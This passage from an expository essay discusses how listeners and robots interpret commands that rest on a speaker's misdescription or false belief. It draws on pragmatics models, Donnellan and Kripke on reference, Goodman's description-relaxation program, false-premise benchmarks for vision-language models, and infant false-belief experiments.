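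He correctly works out what "some" would mean from a speaker who had opened every envelope, but his model of the speaker is wrong. Thinking harder about her choice of words would not help him, and if he assumed a higher $\alpha$, he would be even surer that there is an envelope without a check. Hawkins and colleagues likewise trace some errors with scripted directors to the listener's model of the speaker.

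A listener who can't tell what sort of speaker he has might ask which wrong assumption would do less harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies a version of this question in which a robot learns what a person wants by watching her. The person is literal if she just does what she wants, and pedagogic if she acts to teach the robot. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes she is.

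In their example, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. When grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose that the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and that nobody walks on forbidden grass. A robot that assumes the person is literal then concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, while one that assumes she is pedagogic is certain of it. If she was in fact pedagogic, the first robot is right but not confident enough. If she was literal and just happened to take the pavement, the second robot may be certain of something false, the same kind of error made by the listener who leaves the last envelope unopened.

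Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch never turns out better than the first. Let $U$ be the payoff that the person and the robot share, $H_L$ and $H_P$ the literal and pedagogic person, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ the two robots. Then

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot responds to a pedagogic person as well as any robot could. The second holds because a pedagogic person teaches in order to help the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The last holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

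The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the literal assumption is always the better bet. Suppose the four payoffs are 10, 6, 5 and 4, which fits the ranking. If half of all people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot averages 7 and the literal one 5.5, because mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one loses 4 points, while the opposite mistake loses only 1. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case, which here is 5 instead of 4.

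Their data give a stronger reason for caution than the proof does. They used the recorded behavior of 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe to step on or lost the player points. Half the people played only for their own points. The others also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, and they tended to visit several safe colors or loop over safe tiles. The robots had to infer from these paths which colors were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people playing for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, for whom it was designed, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal robot. It did slightly worse, though that difference could be chance.

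Milli and Dragan suspected that people differ in how much they teach, and they found some evidence for this. But letting the robot estimate how much each person taught made no difference. They found that better predictions of people's behavior don't always lead to better conclusions about what people want. A more detailed speaker model may therefore not fix a listener's errors.

The result gives listeners a reason to be cautious when they infer something from what the speaker left out and have little evidence that she could have included it. It doesn't mean that they should take everything literally, because giving a command is different from demonstrating a path across a grid, and speakers usually do choose their words to be understood. A listener who took everything literally would miss what "the mug" reveals about the speaker.

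### When the listener doubts his own picture

Odd wording can also change a listener's beliefs about the world. *Wonky worlds* (Degen, Tessler and Goodman, 2015) begins with an example in which someone throws 15 marbles into water. Nearly everybody expects all of them to sink, but a witness says, "Some of the marbles sank."

The basic model handles this badly. Suppose the listener is 90% sure beforehand that all 15 marbles sank and certain that at least one did. A literal listener who hears "some" would stay 90% sure that all of them sank, so a speaker who saw them all sink has little reason to prefer "all" to "some". With $\alpha$ at 1, the pragmatic listener is still 81% sure that all of them sank, whereas most readers would conclude that some floated.

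The researchers first asked 60 people how many of 15 objects would sink, break or stick to a wall, for 90 combinations of object and event. Another 120 people answered the same question after reading a witness's remark. In the upper half of the range of prior expectations, the basic model predicts that each additional object the first group expected should raise the second group's estimate after "some" by about one, but the actual increase was 0.18. The second group still knew how the objects normally behave, because when the witness said something irrelevant, such as "What a stupid thing to do", their estimates stayed close to the first group's.

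Degen and colleagues therefore allowed the listener in the model to decide that the situation is abnormal, or "wonky", drop his expectations and treat every number as equally likely. In the marble example, a listener who does this gives less than a 1% chance to all 15 having sunk. Across all the items, the change cut the model's mean squared error from 14.53 to 2.15. Another 60 people rated how normal the objects were. The word "some" made them most suspicious that the objects were abnormal when the event had been very likely or very unlikely to begin with.

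The participants were sensible to believe the witness, because he had watched the marbles and they hadn't. A listener who can see more than the speaker has less reason to defer to the speaker, but he doesn't always see everything. If the woman in the next room asks for "the big mug" and he can see only one mug, she may be wrong about what is in the kitchen, or there may be a second mug behind the kettle.

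### A false belief, an unusual goal or a slip

Degen and colleagues ask whether their participants were revising their beliefs about the objects, the event, what the speaker believed or how she used words. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. The same difficulty, called the identification problem, arises with any odd command. When different combinations of goal and belief would lead a speaker to say the same thing, a listener can't tell from the words alone which combination is the true one.

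Suppose a woman tells her son to put the milk in the cupboard. He knows that the carton holds fresh milk, which belongs in the fridge. She may think it is long-life milk. She may want it to turn sour for baking. Or she may have meant to say "fridge". The numbers below are invented, but they show what the words can and can't tell him:

| Explanation | Before she speaks | Chance of "cupboard" | After she says it | After she repeats it |
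|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it is long-life milk | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| She wants it to turn sour | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| She wants it kept cold and misspoke | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.21 | under 0.01 |

Hearing the command twice almost rules out a slip, assuming that one slip doesn't make another more likely. But it doesn't help decide between the false belief and the unusual goal, because she would say the same words in either case. If the false belief was three times as likely as the unusual goal before she spoke, it would still be three times as likely after she repeated the command ten times. Only the prior probabilities or another kind of evidence can favor one over the other. For example, the false belief becomes unlikely if she watched him pour a glass from the carton and remarked that it was fresh, and a recipe for soda bread on the table would make the unusual goal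 more likely.

The danger is greatest for a listener who hasn't thought of the right explanation. If the son never considers that his mother might be mistaken about the carton, he has only the bottom two rows to choose from. After the first command he is undecided between them, and after the second he is about 99% sure that she wants sour milk. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes this failure in robots that learn from people's physical corrections. Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty only compares its hypotheses with each other, without checking whether any of them is correct.

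A listener can also attribute the oddness to the speaker's poor choice of words. In *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, He and Kaiser (2025) compared models in which the listener revises his view of the common ground, lowers his estimate of the speaker's rationality, or does both. Their combined model predicts that a listener who thinks the speaker less rational will also think the world less odd. That makes sense if the two explanations compete, since a listener who has already blamed the speaker has less left to explain. Contrary to earlier work, they also found that uninformative remarks don't always lead listeners to look for a further explanation, so a listener may not notice that there is anything to explain.

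More context usually helps, but the listener may still be uncertain after using everything he knows, and he then has to decide whether to act on his best guess or ask. How much the uncertainty matters depends on what he would do under each explanation. If the mother is wrong about the carton, the milk should go in the fridge, and if she is baking, it should go in the cupboard. The son with the mugs, however, has no reason to bring any but the blue one, whether she overlooked the red one or was merely careless.

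## Commands that misdescribe the object

Sometimes a speaker has a particular object in mind but describes it wrongly, and nothing in sight fits her words. The philosopher Keith Donnellan gives an example in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966): someone orders "Bring me the book on the table" when there is no book on the table.

Donnellan argues that whether anyone can obey this order depends on how the speaker used the phrase "the book on the table." Suppose she used it to point out a particular book she had in mind. If the listener finds a book beside the table, he can bring it and ask whether it is the one she meant, and it may well be. Donnellan calls this the referential use of a description. The description serves only to pick out the object, so a name or a different description would do just as well.

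Now suppose someone has told her that there is a book on her antique table, where nobody should put anything. She has no particular book in mind and wants whichever one is there. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. If the table is bare, there is no book that she meant, so a listener cannot obey her by bringing a book from the floor or anything else.

Even then, the listener may have something useful to do. The speaker presumably wants the antique table clear and would be glad if he took away a magazine he found there instead of a book. He can still work out her goal even though there is no "right book" to look for.

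### Telling the two uses apart

Donnellan doesn't think the sentence has two meanings or two grammatical structures. The two cases differ in what the speaker intends on that occasion. A listener can get a clue from how the speaker learned about the book, because she probably has that book in mind if she left it there herself, but probably doesn't if she only heard about it.

The clue is not conclusive. In another of Donnellan's examples, everyone believes that Jones murdered Smith, and a speaker argues that anyone who killed Smith so horribly must be insane. The speaker thinks the description "Smith's murderer" fits Jones, but he is talking about whoever did it. If the murderer turns out to be someone else, he can still claim he was right, as long as that person is insane.

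Referential descriptions can also be wrong to different degrees. Donnellan imagines seeing a figure in the distance and asking, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" If the man is carrying an umbrella, the listener can answer the question and correct the mistake. If the figure is a rock, Donnellan thinks the speaker has still referred to something, but the question has no straightforward answer. The speaker fails to refer only if nothing is there, perhaps because of a trick of the light.

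A listener told to "ask the man with the walking stick to come in" can easily do so if the man is holding an umbrella instead, but not if the "man" is a rock or a trick of the light. The listener therefore has to decide whether the speaker has misdescribed an object or there is no object to find.

### What the speaker refers to and what the words refer to

Donnellan's examples were partly an objection to Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, in which "the book on the table" stands for the one thing that fits it, if there is one. Kripke (1977) replies in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* that the examples alone don't refute Russell.

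His reply depends on a distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of course notes, gives the example of someone who says that the police are around the corner and means "let's split". The sentence itself is only about where the police are. Similarly, the semantic referent of a phrase is the object that fits its words, and the speaker's referent is the object she wants to talk about. When the book is on the floor and the table is bare, the phrase has no semantic referent, but the speaker's referent is the book on the floor.

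Kripke guesses that Russell's theory probably does fail in the end, but because of phrases like "the table", which contain too little information to single out one table.

If the speaker used the phrase referentially and the table is bare, a helpful listener brings the book from the floor on either view. Donnellan would say the listener has obeyed the order. Someone who defends Russell with Kripke's distinction can say the listener did what she wanted, although nothing fitted her words. The distinction matters more if something else does fit. Suppose she wants a novel that has slid to the floor, and a cookbook is on the table. The cookbook is then the semantic referent and the novel is the speaker's referent. The listener should bring the novel if he can tell she wants it.

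Leth (2020) argues in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction* that hearers are only ever concerned with the speaker's referent, so the semantic referent has no role in how people interpret each other. For commands this seems mostly right, since a woman who wants her novel won't be satisfied with a cookbook just because it fits her description. But the listener can't see her intention, and the object that fits her description is some of his best evidence for it.

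Smit's *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* (2018) adds the notion of a public referent, which is closer to the listener's position. It is the object that the cues available to everyone at the time indicate the speaker is referring to. If she was reading the novel a few minutes ago and is holding out her hand for it, the cues point to the novel. If she glances at the cookbook as she speaks, they may point to the wrong book, and a listener who brings the cookbook has done as well as anyone could.

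### Which beliefs let a false description work

A false description works only if the listener can still identify the intended object, which depends on what he and the speaker believe about each other. Perrault and Cohen (1981), in *It's for your own good*, analyze inaccurate reference in terms of the speaker's beliefs, the listener's beliefs and the beliefs in their common ground.

Neither the speaker nor the listener has to believe the description. In another of Donnellan's cases, a usurper sits on the throne, and a speaker who knows this asks the usurper's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" The followers can tell whom the speaker means whether or not they think the man is king. Donnellan thinks the reference can succeed even if each side knows that the other doesn't believe he is.

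What the listener needs is an idea of which object the speaker expects the phrase to lead him to. Suppose that the novel has fallen off the table, the listener knows this, and the speaker asks for "the book on the table" because she wants the novel:

| What she believes | What he thinks she believes | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The novel is on the table | The novel is on the table | She means the novel |
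| The novel is on the table | The novel has fallen | She may mean another book |
| The novel has fallen, but he hasn't noticed | The novel is on the table | She means the novel |
| The novel has fallen, but he hasn't noticed | The novel has fallen, but he hasn't noticed | She means the novel |

In the second row, her belief and her words are the same as in the first, but he goes wrong because he thinks she saw the book fall. In the third, she fits her words to what she thinks he believes. He wrongly thinks she is mistaken, but still finds the right book. In the last row, he understands her completely, which requires a belief about what she believes about his beliefs, though he can usually find the right book without understanding her that fully.

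These cases assume that she has one particular book in mind. The philosopher Elmar Unnsteinsson holds that referring works properly only when the speaker has no relevant confusion about which object is which. Suppose she read one copy of a novel yesterday, sees a second copy on the floor today, and takes them for the same book. When she asks for "the book I was reading", she may want the copy with her notes in it and also the copy she is looking at. The listener can't settle this by working out which copy she meant, because she doesn't distinguish between them. He has to consider what she wants the book for, or tell her that there are two.

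### Repairing a description step by step

The basic rational speech act model can't handle a description that fits nothing, because its literal listener rules out every object. Early language programs failed in a similar way, because they looked for an object with every feature the speaker mentioned.

The computer scientist Bradley Goodman (not the Goodman who co-created the rational speech act model) proposed a way around this in *Repairing Reference Identification Failures by Relaxation* (1985) and *Reference Identification and Reference Identification Failures* (1986). He studied dialogues that Philip Cohen and colleagues had collected, in which an expert told an apprentice how to put together a toy water pump from plastic tubes, valves and caps. The apprentices often found the right part from a description that fitted none of them. Goodman's program, called FWIM for "Find What I Mean",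 imitates them by relaxing the description, which means replacing or dropping the features that are most likely to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. Search the objects under discussion for one that fits the whole description. If exactly one fits, take it. If several fit, the description is ambiguous. The repair begins only if none fits.
2. Check whether the problem lies outside the description. For example, the speaker may have moved on to another part of the task without saying so.
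3. Collect the objects that fit part of the description as candidates.
4. Order the features by how likely they are to be wrong, and rank the candidates. A candidate ranks higher if the listener has to relax few features to reach it and if those features come early in the order.
5. Relax the features for each candidate in turn, trying similar values first, such as pink for red.
6. If more than one candidate is left, try the requested action on each.
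7. If the action works, take this as confirmation. If it fails, reconsider the choice of object, the action and any earlier steps, or ask the speaker.

Most of Goodman's theory is about the order in which the listener should relax the features of a description. One rule, based on grammar, is to relax adjectives before prepositional phrases, and prepositional phrases before relative clauses, because a speaker who adds "that is on the main tube" has probably taken some care over the clause. The noun is usually relaxed last.

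Another rule, based on perception, is that the listener should relax colour, material, transparency, shape and function before size and comparisons such as "longer". Goodman expects a speaker to pay more attention when she calls a part "large", which requires comparing it with the others, than when she names a colour.

A listener can also use knowledge of categories. A cylinder is a kind of round object, so the listener can accept a cylinder when the speaker says "rounded". When the rules disagree, the program scores each candidate under each rule and adds up the scores.

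### Colour before shape

Suppose a woman tells her son to put a lid on "the large round blue tin". The shelf holds three tins:

| Tin | Words that fit | Word that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Large round violet tin | large, round | blue |
| Large square blue tin | large, blue | round |
| Small round blue tin | round, blue | large |

Each tin fails on one word of the description, so counting mismatches gives a three-way tie. The grammatical rule doesn't break the tie, because all three words are adjectives. In an example of how the program ranks candidates, Goodman's perceptual rule gives up colour first, then shape, function and size, so the son tries the violet tin first. Violet is also on Goodman's short list of colours similar to blue.

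If the large round lid fits the violet tin, the son has found a tin that matches every part of the description except the colour. If he had dropped the shape requirement first, he would have tried the square tin and seen that the lid didn't fit. But if his mother had said "Bring me the large round blue tin", carrying out the command would not have tested his choice, and he would have had to show her the tin to find out whether it was the right one.

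The program doesn't always relax colour first. In Goodman's longest example, the speaker describes "a rounded piece with a turquoise base" when no part is turquoise. One rule favours relaxing colour and another favours relaxing shape, so the program treats them as equally doubtful. The candidates are a violet tube, a blue stand and an air chamber with a blue base. The program accepts blue or green as turquoise, but not violet, which rules out the tube. The speaker has also said that the piece fits loosely over another one, and a person would try both remaining parts. The program can't handle objects, so it prompts its user to say which one fits.

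One can express the same idea in probabilities by giving each word a chance of being wrong. Suppose the mother gets the colour wrong 10% of the time, the shape 3% and the size 2%, and that these errors are independent. The chance that she would describe the violet tin as she did is $0.10 \times 0.97 \times 0.98$, or about 0.095. For the square tin it is about 0.026, and for the small tin about 0.017. If each tin was equally likely at the start, the violet one now has a probability of 0.68, the square one 0.19 and the small one 0.13.

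The error rates are invented, and they don't account for how close violet is to blue. But unlike a fixed order, they show that the son's first choice, though better than either alternative, would be wrong about a third of the time if he had no way to test it.

### What the apprentices did

Goodman's best evidence for relaxing colour before size is the phrase "the large blue tube". The largest tube in the pump was violet and a smaller one was blue, yet apprentices tended to choose the violet one. This fits his rule, but violet is so close to blue that they may barely have noticed a mismatch. A red tube would have been a better test. The violet tube was also the largest part of the pump, so it may have been an obvious choice whatever the speaker called it.

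Apprentices also corrected errors in number. One expert said to stick "the little hole" of a part over two teeth on a blue cap, but the part had two holes. The apprentice started to fit it, stopped to look at it again, and then put both holes over the teeth without saying anything.

Listeners did worse with unusual comparisons. On an audiotape, a speaker described one part as a "piece of hippopotamus face shape piece of plastic" and another as having a "champagne top sort of looking bottom". The speaker also mentioned "peg holes" on a part that had pegs but no holes. One listener exclaimed "What!" and couldn't go on.

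Extra detail could also cause mistakes. An apprentice who seemed to have found the right part from "a bubbled piece with a blue base" ended up with the wrong one as the expert kept adding information. Goodman suggests that listeners don't expect a speaker to tell them what is obvious, so when one does, they start to suspect they have made a mistake.

These dialogues are good evidence that people repair descriptions and that the repairs can go wrong. They are weaker evidence for the particular order of features, because Goodman presents examples rather than counts and derived many of the rules from the same dialogues. His program was also a small simulation, with about 250 concepts for the pump and its parts. It started from descriptions already in a searchable form, so it didn't have to interpret English.

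### Systems that notice an absent object

Relaxation can do harm when the object isn't there. If the mother's blue tin is in another room, her description was correct, and the son who brings the violet one has brought the wrong tin. Researchers who build vision and robot systems have worked on detecting such cases, which they call false premises.

*See, Say, and Segment* (2023) studies models that mark the part of a picture a phrase describes. It reports that training a general vision-language model for this job made it much worse at telling whether the object was in the picture. The paper trains a model to first check whether the object is there, then tell the user if it isn't, and finally mark it if it is. When the model tells the user that the object is missing, it can also suggest another query or correct an error in the user's description, which is close to what Goodman's listener does.

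The model detected false premises up to 55% better than existing methods. People judged its feedback helpful up to 67% of the time, so even in the best case they didn't judge about a third of it helpful. The models it beat are long out of date.

It is fairly easy to tell that an object is missing from a single picture, because everything relevant is in view, but a robot in a building has to go and look. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests this with navigation instructions in which a language model has replaced the target with something plausible that isn't there. An agent that can't recognise that the target is missing may settle for a similar object or search forever. Simply giving it the option of answering "not found" can make it give up before it has searched enough. Similarly, a person sent for the book on the table can see from a bare table that the description is wrong, but he has to look around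 the room before he can say that there is no book.

It is also hard to tell whether a robot has noticed a false premise. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into a robot's movements. A robot that fails to pick up an absent blue cup may have recognised that the cup isn't there, or it may just be bad at picking up cups. The benchmark therefore pairs each false-premise task with a matching one in which the premise is true. A robot counts as refusing only if it succeeds at the true version, fails at the false one, and holds back the movements that belong to the original task. The last condition excludes robots that fail without refusing, such as one that reaches for the wrong cup and drops it.

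Some robots may hardly use the words in an instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone, without instructions, succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. The scenes in training and testing were so alike that the model could usually guess the task from the picture. Such a robot would hand over the only folder on a desk whether someone asked for a blue folder, a green folder or a stapler. If the speaker misdescribed the folder, the robot would only appear to have worked out what they meant.

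Training a model to reject one kind of false premise may not help with a related kind. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training a model on 12,000 examples, half of which had a false premise about a valid image. The researchers then tested it on reasonable questions about invalid images, which it should have declined to answer. Its score for answering anyway (lower is better) rose from 0.447 to 0.739 after the training. The same training method with the researchers' own data produced a score of 0.061. The size of the effect is uncertain because the result comes from a single training run on one model. But a developer can't assume that a robot that has learned to say "there is no blue cup" will also say it can't see when its camera is covered.

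### When the wrong object fits

Goodman's repair starts only when nothing fits the description. If the speaker misdescribes the object she wants and her words exactly fit another one, the program picks that other object in its first step. The listener who finds a cookbook on the table and doesn't know about the novel on the floor makes the same mistake.

In one of the telephone dialogues, the expert had the apprentice stand the pump's main tube on its blue base, then said there was still "a bottom hole" to fill. The expert meant the lower of two holes in the side of the tube. The apprentice turned the tube over and saw a hole in the base, which matched that description at least as well. He seemed unsure and asked, "On the very bottom?" The expert, still thinking of the side hole, said yes. The apprentice then fitted the red valve into the base without any trouble.

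Neither of the usual safeguards worked. Trying the action revealed nothing because it succeeded. The apprentice's question didn't help because "the very bottom" was as ambiguous as "a bottom hole". Asking "In the blue base?" might have worked better because it names the part.

In another call, an apprentice put the same valve into the same wrong hole. The expert added that the valve only fitted loosely and didn't have to fit right, which was true of the correct hole but also accounted for any looseness in the wrong one. The apprentice then put the next part, a spout, on the base as well. When he couldn't tell which end of the spout to attach, he asked about that and not about the hole.

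The probabilistic version can in principle detect such an error. Suppose the shelf also holds a large round blue tin, and the mother wants the violet one but gets the colour wrong. With the same error rates, her words are nine times as likely if she means the blue tin as if she means the violet one. The son should therefore choose the violet tin only if he had reason to think it more than nine times as likely before she spoke. He might have such a reason if he knew that the lid was for the flour and that she keeps the flour in the violet tin.

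The apprentices lacked this knowledge. Goodman points out that an expert understands what the parts of a pump do, while an apprentice has to go by features such as shape, and the hole in the base was the right shape for the valve.

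## Commands that rest on a false belief about the situation

A listener can know which object a speaker means and still do something useless by following her words. Suppose a carpenter keeps her drill in a red toolbox and her sander in a blue one, and a colleague swaps the two tools while she is out. She comes back and asks her helper for the red toolbox because she wants the drill. Her description of the box is correct, but if the helper brings it, she gets the sander. He has to work out what she wants the box for, given what she thinks is in it.

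In Keysar, Lin and Barr's bag experiment, adults often failed to use what they knew about a speaker's false belief. So it was surprising when two groups of psychologists reported that infants well under two years old could.

### A swap the speaker didn't see

Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2010), in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others’ referential communication*, used a set-up much like the carpenter's. It went as follows:

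1. The speaker let the infant handle two unfamiliar objects, the spout of a watering can and a lemon squeezer. She put each in its own box, closed the lids and left the room.
2. A second woman crept out from behind a curtain, swapped the objects, gestured to the infant to keep quiet and hid again.
3. The speaker came back, pointed to one of the closed boxes and said that there was "a sefo" in it.
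4. She opened both boxes without looking inside and asked, "Can you get the sefo for me?"

The speaker used the same words and gestures in both conditions. In the false-belief condition, she missed the swap, so she must have meant "sefo" to refer to the object she had put in the box she pointed to, which was now in the other box. In the true-belief condition, she came back in time to watch the swap, so she meant the object that was now in the box she pointed to.

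In the false-belief condition, nine of the 12 infants went to the box the speaker hadn't pointed to. In the true-belief condition, nine of the 12 went to the box she had pointed to. In a second experiment the speaker said "it" instead of "the sefo", and the numbers were 10 of 12 in the false-belief condition and 11 of 12 in the true-belief condition.

In both experiments, however, the speaker first asked, "Do you remember what I put in here?" Infants could have chosen the other box by taking that question literally, because what she had put there was now in the other box. The third experiment replaced this question with "Do you know what's in here?" and tested only the false-belief condition. Nine of 12 infants still chose the other box, which made 28 of 36 across the three experiments.

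Southgate and colleagues considered whether infants might follow a simple rule that people who haven't seen something will get it wrong. They doubted that this rule could lead an infant to the other box. But with only two boxes it could, because an infant who thinks the speaker has the wrong box has only one other to try. A third box containing a third object would have been a better test.

### Attempts to repeat the result

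Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, repeated the experiment in two German laboratories, with infants of the original age and with older children. These are the numbers who chose the box the speaker pointed to, which is the wrong box if she missed the swap and the right one if she saw it:

| Listeners | She missed the swap | She saw the swap |
|---|---|---|
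| 17 months, Southgate and colleagues | 8 of 36 | 20 of 24 |
| 17 months, Wenzel and colleagues | 15 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 2 years, original procedure | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 2 years, speaker can't reach the boxes | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 years, speaker needs the object for a game | 18 of 24 | 10 of 12 |
| 3 years | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| 3½ to 4½ years | 24 of 24 | not tested |

The 17-month-olds chose much the same way whether or not the speaker had seen the swap. Many of them had trouble with the warm-up, in which they had to fetch familiar objects from the boxes, but those who met the original standard in the warm-up did no better than the rest. Failure to understand the game therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

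The 2-year-olds might also have failed because, in the original task, the speaker could easily pick up the object she asked for, and it hardly mattered which one she got. The two altered versions addressed this possibility. In one, the researchers put the speaker behind a blocked doorway. In the other, she came back with her hands full of a large toy, such as a slingshot, and needed the right objects to play with it. Neither change improved the children's performance.

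When 48 adults watched a video of the scene, most understood the request as Southgate and colleagues intended and said they would hand over the object from the other box. So the task makes sense, but it may be unusually hard for young children, because they have to choose a different box from the one an adult is pointing at. Wenzel and colleagues cite a study by Palmquist and Jaswal in which preschoolers had to say which of two people knew where an object was. The children usually picked the person who had hidden it, but when both people pointed at a cup, the children did no better than chance.

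The oldest children in Wenzel and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. All 24 followed the pointing when the speaker asked for the object. When the experimenters showed them pictures and asked which object she thought was in the box, they answered at chance, which was better than getting every answer wrong, as they had with the request. This suggests that children understand more about beliefs than their responses to the request show. A few of the 3-year-olds also seem to have understood. Six of the 24 whose speaker missed the swap told her about the second woman or the swap, and five of those six chose the right box, compared with three of the other 18.

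Other attempts gave mixed results. Király and colleagues found the expected difference in 3-year-olds but not consistently in 18-month-olds, and two other groups didn't find it in children aged two to four. Wenzel and colleagues can't tell whether their experimenters engaged the infants less well than the original ones did, or whether the first result was a fluke or an overestimate. Either way, the claim that 17-month-olds use a speaker's false belief to interpret requests now has little reliable support.

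### Helping an adult with the wrong box

The other influential study, *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), used an adult's struggle with a box in place of a spoken command. A man played with a toy caterpillar, put it in one of two boxes and went to fetch his keys. While he was away, a woman and the child moved the caterpillar to the other box as a trick and locked both boxes with a pin. The man came back, tried and failed to open the box where he had left the caterpillar, and looked disappointed. The child could then help him. If the child hesitated, the adults gave prompts, finally asking the child outright to open a box.

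In the true-belief condition, the man stayed and watched the woman move the toy caterpillar. When he tugged at the empty box, he couldn't be looking for the toy, so he presumably wanted that box open for some other reason. Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, points out that in both conditions the woman locked the boxes out of his sight, so he didn't know about the pin and needed help.

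| Age | He missed the move: went to the box with the toy | He saw the move: went to the box he had tried |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

The children's attempts to tell the man where the toy was fit their choices. Seven of the 12 older children who knew he had missed the move tried to tell him, and only one did so when he had seen it. The results for the 16-month-olds are less convincing, since they went for the toy nearly half the time even when the man had watched it move. The table also leaves out 18 of the 18-month-olds and 26 of the 16-month-olds who never helped, so it describes only infants who were willing to help a stranger.

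Buttelmann and colleagues argue that the man's ignorance alone can't explain these results. A child who thought the man didn't know where the toy was would have no reason to fetch it when he tugged at a different box. She has to think he believes the toy is in the box he is tugging. In a later experiment by Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2013), 18-month-olds handed an adult a block or a spoon depending on what he believed a box contained.

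### Knowing what someone wants without knowing what they believe

*Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simpler explanation. In the false-belief condition, the adult has been enjoying the toy, has to stop to get her keys, and is tricked. Even before she touches any box, a child can expect her to want the toy back. In the true-belief condition, she stands by while someone else moves the toy, which suggests that she has lost interest in it or that it was never hers. On this account, the child learns the adult's goal from what happened earlier, sees her look in the wrong place, and helps.

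The researchers call this kind of reasoning teleology. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) describe understanding another person's action as much like deciding what to do oneself. A child who sees rain falling on a birthday cake knows that the cake should be under a shelter and knows where the shelter is. These facts are reason enough for anyone to move the cake, so the child doesn't need to consider what anybody thinks.

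The researchers first repeated the original study with 28 children, mostly older than the infants. When the adult had missed the move, 13 of 14 helped her get the toy, including two who first opened the empty box, apparently to show her it was empty. When she had seen the move, 8 of 14 still went for the toy, and the difference between the conditions could be due to chance.

Their main test added a third box, which had never held the toy. The adult again didn't see the toy being moved, but this time she tried to open the third box. She knew the toy had never been in it, so a child who infers her goal from her belief should conclude that she wants the box open for some reason other than getting the toy. Of the 24 children who chose either that box or the one with the toy, 18 chose the one with the toy. The extra box also made the results noisier, because children tended to approach whichever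 box was in the middle.

Priewasser and colleagues also describe an earlier challenge by Allen, in which the adult tried to open the box that held the toy, believing it was empty. Allen reasoned that children who consider her belief would direct her to the empty box. The children in the study instead helped her get the toy. Priewasser and colleagues find this argument unpersuasive, even though it favours their side, because someone who tries to open a box she thinks is empty doesn't necessarily want any empty box.

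Other attempts to repeat the helping task have had mixed results. Wenzel and colleagues call the original findings at least partially replicable, but one of the studies they cite, by Crivello and Poulin-Dubois, reports a failure to replicate them. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020) tested infants at 18 months with interactive tasks, including one on false belief, and again at five years. If the infants who passed already had older children's understanding, they should have scored higher at five, but the early and late scores were unrelated. A noisy test at 18 months could hide a real connection, so this is only weak evidence against early understanding.

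### Working backwards from the command to the goal

Inverse planning is a formal account of how a listener could recover the speaker's goal from a command. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. The listener works backward from the command to the goal that would make it a sensible thing to say, then plans for that goal himself.

Let $g$ be the speaker's goal, $c$ her command and $b$ what she believes about the situation. If the listener knows what she believes, then

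$$P(g \mid c, b) \propto P(c \mid g, b)\, P(g)$$

This is the formula for the two mugs with the belief already settled. Planning supplies the first term on the right, because a speaker tends to choose commands that she expects to get her what she wants with little effort:

$$P(c \mid g, b) \propto \exp\big(-\alpha\, K_b(c, g)\big)$$

Here $K_b(c, g)$ is the effort she thinks it would take to reach her goal if the listener carried out the command, and $\alpha$ has the same role as in the rational speech act model. The listener then chooses the action $a$ that should take the least effort in the situation as it really is, $s$:

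$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid c, b)\, K_s(a, g)$$

The costs are worked out from her beliefs when he infers the goal and from the facts when he acts on it.

Take the carpenter, who believes that the drill is still in the red toolbox. Suppose she could ask for either box. She might want the drill, the sander or the red box itself, perhaps to load it into the van. Getting the right box costs one unit of effort, and getting the wrong one costs four because the helper has to go back. With $\alpha$ at 1, she asks for the box she thinks is right about 95% of the time. The last column shows what a helper would conclude if he forgot that she doesn't know about the swap:

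| She wants | Before she speaks | After "the red toolbox", using her belief | After it, using the real contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drill | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The sander | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| The red box itself | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The forgetful helper decides that she probably wants the sander, and he will feel he was right when he looks in the red box. The other helper thinks she probably wants the drill, which is in the blue box. Bringing the blue box has an expected loss of about 1.9, compared with 3.1 for the red one. If carrying both has a loss of 2 whatever she wants, he should bring only the blue box, though the difference is small. If the probability that she wants the drill falls below two-thirds, he should bring both.

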